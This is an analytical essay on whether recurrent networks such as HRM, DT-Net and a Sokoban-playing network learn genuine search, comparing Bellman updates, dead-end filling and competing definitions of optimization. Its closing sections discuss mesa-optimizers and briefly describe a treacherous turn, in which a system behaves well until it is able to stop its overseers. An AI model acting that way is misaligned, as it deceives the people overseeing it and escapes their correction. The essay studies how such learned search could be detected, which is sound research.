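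HRM also failed on some extremely easy puzzles. When only one row or one cell was blank, it kept the right answer about 75% of the time, and it sometimes never found the single missing digit. The training puzzles were all hard, so HRM had little training on nearly complete grids. Ren and Liu eliminated these failures by adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in.

They then gave HRM more attempts at each test puzzle by relabelling the digits to create nine equivalent versions and by using ten sets of weights saved during training. The final answer was the majority vote among the runs that halted.

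| Attempts | Original training | With easier copies |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions of the weights | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Relabelling doesn't make a puzzle easier, so a method that applied the rules of sudoku consistently would not benefit from it. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Each run is deterministic, though, so a "guess" here means the first attractor the state reaches.

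On mazes, by contrast, correct answers nearly always appeared in the earliest segments, and false attractors were rare. In most failures, the state kept changing when it should have stayed the same. Voting among ten saved versions of the weights raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, but swapping the start and goal raised it only to 76.7%. These results fit overthinking better than repeated guessing.

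### Refining or guessing

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate grids and suggested that its sudoku strategy resembles depth-first search, with backtracking from dead ends. On mazes, HRM appeared to explore several paths and then eliminate the bad ones. The researchers present these interpretations as preliminary. The apparent backtracking on sudoku, where digits change and then change back, could also result from the network's state moving between attractors.

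Rodrigues and Kang argue instead that HRM gradually refines a solution. They found that the average number of wrong cells per sudoku falls steadily over the 16 segments. But an average can hide sudden jumps. Suppose ten puzzles each start with 30 wrong cells, and at each segment one more of them jumps to a perfect answer. The average then falls by exactly three cells per segment, although no puzzle improves gradually. In Ren and Liu's own data, the average loss curve was smooth although the individual curves were not.

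Interventions give better evidence about where the solution is stored. When Rodrigues and Kang set z_H to zero at a single segment, the share of correct sudoku cells fell by 6.8 points for the first segment and 26.0 for the last, when HRM has no time left to recover. Freezing z_H near the start lowered the share by 9.1 points, freezing it halfway through had little effect, and freezing z_L made almost no difference. When they inserted z_H from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's given digits. These results show that z_H carries the evolving sudoku answer. They don't show whether it evolves in small steps, because freezing the state early would also prevent a later jump.

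On mazes, z_L and z_H have different roles. From the fifth segment onwards, replacing z_L with the state from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing z_H had little effect until the last segment, where it reduced the share by 26 points. The intermediate route seems to be in z_L, although the final answer still depends on z_H.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes that predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell breaks a row, column or box constraint. However, removing the probes' directions from HRM's state did no more damage than removing random directions, so there is no evidence that HRM relies on the probes' directions.

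They then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. Such removals did far more damage in another HRM, trained with gradients through all the updates of a segment, but removing random features still hurt accuracy as much as removing the most active ones. This suggests that the computation is spread widely across the state.

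Rodrigues and Kang call the process "constraint-aware iterative refinement". Their probes show that information about constraints is present, but their removal test gives no sign that HRM uses it in this form. Ren and Liu's curves are more informative about individual sudoku puzzles, and they show long periods without visible progress. There may still be progress that the curves don't show. One deduction in sudoku can also determine many other cells, so a gradual process could end in a sudden solution.

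### Training the state to settle on a solution

If false attractors are the problem, one remedy could be to train models so that only correct answers are stable. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) aim to do this in *Equilibrium Reasoners*. They also run more iterations and combine runs from several random starting states. With an effective depth of up to 40,000 layers, their method scores over 99% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 2.6% for feed-forward models. Accuracy rises as the states converge more closely, which supports their account, although HRM also converges to false attractors.

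The Contraction Mapping Model, from *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), enforces convergence to a stable equilibrium. If its updates are a contraction in the strict sense, they have only one fixed point, so a false attractor can't exist alongside a correct one. That fixed point could still be a wrong answer.

Other attempts to enforce settling have had mixed results. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's updates with a fixed-point solver, which slowed training and made the model generalize worse. Glass and colleagues retrained two fixed-point models with TRM's data and training budget. Their best average scores were 71.1% and 73.6%, well below TRM's 88.3%. The first model's originally reported score was 94.2%, but that took longer training and about 100 times as many network applications per test puzzle. Settling may be useful mainly when a model can run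 for a very long time.

### More iterations or more attempts

Running the model for longer helps on Sudoku. Glass and colleagues trained their single-state model with up to 16 segments and tested the same weights with different segment limits.

| Segments in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

These are single runs without voting, so extra iterations solve puzzles that shorter runs do not. The gains are smaller than they would be under the simplest version of guessing, in which every segment has the same independent chance of solving any unsolved puzzle. Doubling the number of segments would then square the failure rate, taking it from 8.8% at 16 segments to 0.8% at 32. It fell only to 5.2%. The remaining puzzles must be harder for the model, either because they need more work or because their false attractors are harder to escape. The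 scores alone don't show which.

Making more attempts at each puzzle also improves accuracy. According to Glass and colleagues, a probabilistic version of TRM scores 98.75% by running many noisy copies in parallel and using the halting output to choose among them. Another method scores 97% by taking the answer from the first copy to halt. Both methods depend on the model's ability to recognize a correct grid, which is much easier in sudoku than finding one.

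A fair test would compare one run of 64 segments with four runs of 16 from different starting states, on puzzles sorted by difficulty. If later segments build on earlier ones, the long run should do better on the hardest puzzles. If they mainly give the model new chances to escape a false attractor, the four short runs should do at least as well, as long as the halting output can identify a correct answer. On Maze-Hard, most answers appear in the first segments, so extra iterations can improve the results much less.

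## Whether repeated local updates amount to search

Better experiments could show whether HRM refines a single sudoku grid or jumps from one guess to another. People agree on what a Bellman update does but define "search" differently, so experiments alone can't settle whether the update is a search.

### Four definitions

Hubinger and colleagues give the strictest definition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches possible weights for ones with a low loss, and so does a program that generates plans and keeps the best one. The researchers concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a particular network is one.

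Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish plans from search in their work on the Sokoban network. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take. A search algorithm evaluates many plans by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network can therefore have a plan without searching for it, just as a commuter can know the way to work without comparing routes every morning.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its behaviour over time instead of its internal structure. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a crew building a house, because they will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. A feed-forward network that identifies faces does not qualify.

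Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two by moving an estimate x downhill on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x in the middle of the run, the estimate still returns to 1.414. (Flint says that this works from any number, which isn't quite right. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, and from 100 its steps are so large that the estimate grows without bound.)

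*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only its final choice has to be good. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world, so every decision counts. Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, which excludes thermostats, plants, and probably guided missiles if they steer by formula without comparing options. A chess program belongs to both clusters because it steers a single game toward a good result and selects each move by searching.

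For the networks discussed here, Flint's definition is close to path independence. A network that reaches the same small set of states from any starting state more or less automatically counts as an optimizing system. The definition is therefore easy to test but very permissive. Repeatedly replacing s with s/2 + 3 qualifies, because s approaches 6 from any starting value. Solving s = s/2 + 3 by algebra also gives 6 but does not qualify, because no state moves towards a target. The definition seems a poor way to identify search, since it separates these two calculations even though neither compares alternatives.

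The definition also distinguishes between rules that give identical answers. Plain dead-end filling doesn't meet it because it can't reopen a cell on the route once it has been filled, but the version with directional signals does meet it on loop-free mazes. DT-Net meets it for at least one disturbance, in which its state is replaced with one from another maze.

### The best of a billion routes

The most obvious argument for calling Bellman updates a search is the number of routes they deal with. For example, a graph can be a chain of 30 diamonds joined end to end, with two two-step paths through each diamond. It has only 91 nodes, but more than a billion (2³⁰) routes lead from one end to the other without turning back.

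Bellman updates take 60 rounds to find which of these routes has the lowest total edge weight. Each round computes 240 sums, one for each direction of each of the 120 edges, so the whole run takes 14,400 sums. A program that scored the routes one at a time would have to score over a billion of them to find the same route.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of routes measures the size of the problem and is little evidence about the procedure used to solve it. For example, the formula x = 3 gives the lowest point of (x − 3)² out of infinitely many candidates, and using it involves no search. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap to argue similarly that a good result doesn't show that the system producing it optimized anything.

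The individual updates are better evidence. If the estimates start at infinity, every finite estimate is the cost of an actual walk to the goal. If A–B costs 10 in the looped example graph, node A's estimate drops from 11, the cost of A–B–G, to 5, the cost of A–C–D–E–B–G. This update compares two complete routes from A by total cost and keeps the cheaper one.

The same rule can also run without comparing real routes. If every step has length 1 and every estimate starts at 0, S has an estimate of 1 after one round, although no one-step walk leads from S to G. The estimates still become correct two rounds later. Whether the updates compare routes therefore depends on the starting values as well as the rule. This matters for learned networks because their starting states need not correspond to any route.

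### The overlap with heuristic search

Computer scientists have treated dynamic programming and search as related for decades. In *The Composite Decision Process*, Kumar and Kanal (1983) present a single formulation of search procedures that covers heuristic search, dynamic programming, and branch and bound, which discards a group of candidates once it can show that none beats the best found so far. A conference summary of the same model, *New insights into the relationships among branch and bound, dynamic programming and heuristic search procedures*, describes "great confusion" in the literature about what dynamic programming is.

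Richard Korf's work on real-time search provides a more exact link. Korf (1988), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, studied problem solvers that must commit to each move before they know the whole route. One of his algorithms, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), keeps an estimate h of the distance from each state to the goal. In its simplest form, it does the following at state n:

1. For each neighbour n′, add the cost of the step, k(n, n′), to the neighbour's estimate h(n′).
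2. Store the lowest of these sums as the new h(n).
3. Move to the neighbour that gave the lowest sum.

Step 2 is a Bellman update, applied only to the state where the solver currently is.

The looped example graph shows the effect. Suppose every step has length 1 and every estimate starts at 0. On its first trip from S, the solver reaches A, where B and C both give a sum of 1. If it chooses C, it goes the long way round to G and leaves every node it visits with an estimate of 1. On the next trip, B and C tie again, because both have an estimate of 1. If the solver goes the long way a second time, C's estimate rises to 2. From then on, the sums at A are always 2 for B and 3 for C, so the solver takes the short route.

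C's true distance from G is 3, but the solver doesn't need to learn this if it always starts at S. Korf proves that the estimates become exact along every optimal path from the starting states, as long as the initial estimates aren't too high and the solver breaks ties at random. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) extended LRTA* to problems in which moves have uncertain results.

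LRTA*, a well-known search algorithm, shares a formula with the Bellman update, but it also determines which states to update. A network that updates every cell at every iteration doesn't make this choice. Korf's solvers can also look several moves ahead and drop any line of moves that is already no better than the best one found. On a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, he ran Real-Time A*, a close relative of LRTA*, with a lookahead of 25 moves. It examined about 4,000 positions per move and found solutions of about 400 moves, roughly four times his estimate of the optimal length. Updating every position would have been impossible, since the puzzle has about 8 × 10²⁴ of them.

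Geffner similarly distinguishes dynamic programming from heuristic search in a paper on an algorithm called Learning in Depth-First Search. Dynamic programming provides a unified framework but no algorithms for large spaces, while heuristic search can handle large spaces but lacks a common foundation. By this standard, a Bellman network has the framework but lacks what makes search practical in large spaces.

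Some of this literature can support the opposite conclusion. Writing in 1990 about Dyna, a family of systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it, Sutton says one advantage of dynamic programming is that it need not consider the extremely large number of possible action sequences. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires considering many plans, which is close to what Sutton says dynamic programming avoids. But he also bases the theory of Dyna partly on AI methods for planning and search. The older work is good evidence that dynamic programming is a planning method, but it doesn't settle whether every planning method searches.

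### Missing candidates and a built-in objective

Bellman updates score whole routes without storing them. Node A stores the number 5, which is a score for the route A–C–D–E–B–G, but it has no list of the steps. The route doesn't exist in one place until a walker follows the estimates. So the objection that these updates aren't a search because they never form or score a whole candidate is right only about forming one.

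Requiring a stored list of candidates would also exclude procedures that nearly everyone accepts as search. Gradient descent holds one set of weights and keeps changing it. Game-tree search, which Demski places firmly on the selection side, can't evaluate a move directly, so it searches for good moves in the positions that follow and passes their values back up the tree. If passing values back from smaller problems disqualified Bellman updates, it would disqualify ordinary chess programs too.

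Another objection is that the objective is built into the update rule, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent it explicitly. However, some of the objective is data, since a user can move the goal or change any step cost without changing the rule. The rule fixes that costs add up along a route and that a lower total is better.

Suppose a user instead wants the route whose most expensive single step is as cheap as possible. The update then becomes

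d(i) = min over neighbours j of max( w(i, j), d(j) )

If the step from A to B costs 3 and every other step costs 1, ordinary Bellman updates send a walker at A through B, because that route costs 4 in total and the route through C costs 5. The new rule gives 3 for B and 1 for C, so the walker goes through C. Changing the rule in a trained network would mean changing its weights.

The user could get the same choice here by squaring the step costs, since the totals would then be 10 through B and 5 through C. Quite a few criteria can be expressed through step costs like this, but others can't, at least not with one number per node. For example, if the walker must pass through C at some point, whether a step is good depends on whether the walker has already visited C, and d(i) doesn't record that.

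Requiring an explicit objective is also stricter than ordinary usage. Flint's square-root program computes the objective, (x² − 2)², but never uses the result, because it moves x using a separate formula for the slope. Deleting the line that computes the objective wouldn't change the program's answer, and the program would still be a textbook case of optimization. Bellman updates may therefore count as optimization too, even though their objective exists only as part of the rule. But because the objective is part of the rule, there is good reason to expect that they'll be hard to redirect towards a different kind of objective.

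On balance, Bellman updates can reasonably be called a search over routes with a mostly fixed objective, though a strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues could still reject that description. The case for calling dead-end filling a search is much weaker, because none of its quantities ranks one route above another.

### Five questions for each mechanism

The table shows whether dead-end filling, Bellman updates, the Sokoban network and the recurrent network trained on Lichess chess puzzles each hold alternatives, compare them, work with a new goal cell, work with a new criterion, and improve with more iterations. Answering these questions separately is more useful than giving each mechanism a single label, which hides most of these differences.

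| | Dead-end filling | Bellman updates | Sokoban network | Chess network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds alternatives | Only as cells that are still open | Yes, as cost estimates at neighbouring nodes | Yes, but shown on only one level | Unknown |
| Compares them | No | Yes, by total cost | Yes, by signal strength at single squares | Unknown |
| Works with a new goal cell | Yes, in a fresh run | Yes, even during a run | Yes, targets differ between levels | Has no goal cell |
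| Works with a new criterion | No | Only if step costs can express it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Improves with more iterations | Until the deepest side branch has closed | Until the estimates settle | Yes, up to a point | Hardly |

(The entry on changing the goal during a run assumes positive step costs and a goal that every node can reach.)

Holding alternatives is of little use without comparing them. Like a road map that shows every route between two towns, dead-end filling leaves two routes open in a looped maze without comparing them.

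The Sokoban network also has something that looks like a score, an output that reinforcement learning trained to estimate the reward still to come. In the 2024 study, a linear probe that read the whole state recovered 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, while probes that read single squares recovered 41% to 79%. Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the single-square readings gave the values of different plans, but found no such pattern.

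The network therefore represents how well a level is likely to go, but there is no evidence that this estimate affects which plan it chooses. That choice depends on the path signals, which are a different quantity.

Handling a new goal cell is a weak test of search, because the goal is part of the input and a pocket calculator also handles new inputs. Moving the goal during a run is a slightly stronger test. When Bansal and colleagues did this, DT-Net corrected its route within a few iterations, but that shows only that its rule keeps responding to the input.

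Testing the Sokoban network with a new criterion would be much more informative, but nobody appears to have tried it. Sokoban players distinguish between solutions with the fewest moves and those with the fewest pushes, which can differ. If one small change to the network's state made it select solutions with fewer pushes on every level, that would be good evidence that it represents its objective separately from its method. Bush and colleagues' steering experiments changed the network's route on a particular level, but not its general criterion for selecting routes.

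Improvement with more iterations is the least informative property, although researchers often cite it as a sign of planning. A flood fill and a network that sweeps along a bit string both improve with more iterations. The improvement suggests planning only if the extra time lets a system consider more alternatives, rather than just letting information travel further.

In the 2024 Sokoban study, extra thinking time helped most on levels with long optimal solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on each level. This fits a network that gradually builds a plan better than one that works through many options. The evidence is modest, because A* has its own way of estimating the remaining distance, so the levels that are hard for A* may differ from those that are hard for the network.

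Most of the benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for them. If so, further training can replace some of the computation that looks like search.

The chess network's entries are mostly unknown, but a chess board allows a cleaner test than a maze does. Information can cross the whole board in a single iteration, so distance alone can't explain a later change in the output. Researchers could take pairs of positions that differ in one piece, where that piece matters only after the opponent's reply, and record the iteration at which the network's preferred moves start to differ. If this happened at later iterations for pieces that matter further into the line of play, the network would probably be looking ahead step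 by step.

### A learned optimizer of little use

The researcher who described the two kinds of paint spreading through a maze, in the informal experiment of February 2023, judged that the network is technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points that a user marks. But the researcher considered its range of goals too limited for it to be much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

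The reason given for the first half of this verdict is not strong, because connecting any two marked points means working with a new goal cell, which the flood also does. The verdict is right under Flint's definition, since the state moves to the correct route from many starting points, but it is probably wrong under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because dead-end filling doesn't score routes or need to. The network's behaviour on looped mazes supports this reading, since it leaves in loops that any scoring of routes would remove.

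The second half is more defensible, though the limited range of goals is only part of the reason. Even a network that could connect a thousand points would be a poor model of search if it only eliminated dead ends. Such a network is still informative, because its outputs look like exploration and its rule is approximately known. This experiment began the research that led to the interpretation of the Sokoban network.

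### Clean algorithms or a mixture

Other alignment researchers doubt that learned search will look like any textbook algorithm. They expect a mixture of heuristics, some of which use parts of search procedures. They compare this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and, instead of running a tree search, relies on habits shaped by years of slower analysis. On this view, no clear threshold separates networks that search from networks that don't, and looking for a distinct search module is likely to fail.

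The main argument for this view is that implementing search would waste an ordinary feed-forward network's weights. A textbook search applies one step over and over, and the network would need a separate copy of that step in every layer. The view's proponents add that they would have to rethink this argument for networks with more recurrence, such as those that repeat a block.

The evidence from repeated blocks is mixed and seems to depend on the task. On loop-free mazes that start at a dead end, DT-Net matches a simple rule almost perfectly, but Knutson and colleagues could not identify an algorithm in the versions they trained on mazes with loops. The Sokoban network has recognizable parts but also channels with no clear meaning, and HRM's computation seems to be spread widely across its state.

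The messy picture fits better as tasks get harder, but the networks also differ in architecture and training. A network can also look messy because researchers haven't yet found the right way to describe it. For example, DT-Net's outputs on looped mazes would have looked like a jumble of errors to anyone who hadn't thought of dead-end filling.

Proponents of the messy view also predicted that networks trained on small knapsack problems would not rediscover dynamic programming. The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit, and dynamic programming solves it by first finding the best value for every smaller limit. A critic replied that a network might well rediscover the method if it had more layers than the largest weight limit. One researcher who shares the messy view said that finding dynamic programming in a network would considerably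 change their mind about mesa-optimization.

### Finding out whether a network is a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues use mazes to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. A general method for finding routes has a shorter description than a list of every turn through one long maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general optimization algorithm, even from a single maze.

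Dead-end filling exposes a gap in this argument. It is general, at least on loop-free mazes, and short enough that one 3×3 filter with a threshold can carry it out, but it is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A preference for short descriptions can therefore produce a general method that doesn't search. They acknowledge that some tasks don't need a mesa-optimizer, such as tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly. Loop-free mazes seem to be another such task.

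Their mathematical model has a similar gap. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on giving the system the ability to supply x bits by itself in each situation, and it divides the rest equally among the situations. The total for each situation is then

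(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, each bit the system can supply takes 2 bits of preparation per situation, so it is best to prepare everything in advance. With 20 situations, each takes only half a bit, so it is best to leave all the work to the system. With 10 situations, the two options are equally good.

Mazes are far beyond that point. A 5×5 grid of nodes has 557,568,000 spanning trees, each of which gives a different 9×9 maze. The model correctly predicts that a network should work out each route when it receives the maze. But this prediction doesn't show that the network searches, because the model counts only how many options the system eliminates, and closing dead ends eliminates options without comparing any.

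DT-Net also has several features that Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour mesa-optimizers, including shared weights, recurrence and a memory that carries over between steps. The progressive loss slightly counteracts this by rewarding speed, which they expect to favour ready-made heuristics. A favourable architecture evidently isn't enough when the training problems never require a comparison. Mazes with several routes of different lengths would be a better test for search, although a network could still learn a rough substitute for comparing the routes.

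Even an agreed definition might not settle particular cases. *Defining optimization*, an undated research overview, notes that a formal definition can be exact without providing a practical way to check whether something is an optimizing system. It therefore also calls for approximate methods that work on real systems.

One such method would be to give a network two half-finished candidates and vary separately which one is better and which one has the stronger signal. A network that ranks candidates by an objective should choose the better one regardless of signal strength. The Sokoban test with half-finished routes of 13 and 7 squares came close to this, and the network chose the longer route when that route had the stronger signal. The network therefore seems to choose between plans without measuring how good they are. This is very different from dead-end filling, but it does not amount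 to evaluating each plan by its predicted outcome.

The result of such a test would matter for safety, but a negative result would not show that a network is safe. Demski argues that a control process could become severely misaligned without searching internally, though it would be less likely to explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Demski adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

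Small maze networks are too limited to pose either danger, but researchers could use them to check methods for detecting search. Such a method should give a negative result on exact dead-end filling, no matter how much the intermediate pictures look like exploration, and a positive result on a program that lists routes and scores each one. Its result on Bellman updates would show which definition of search it tests.
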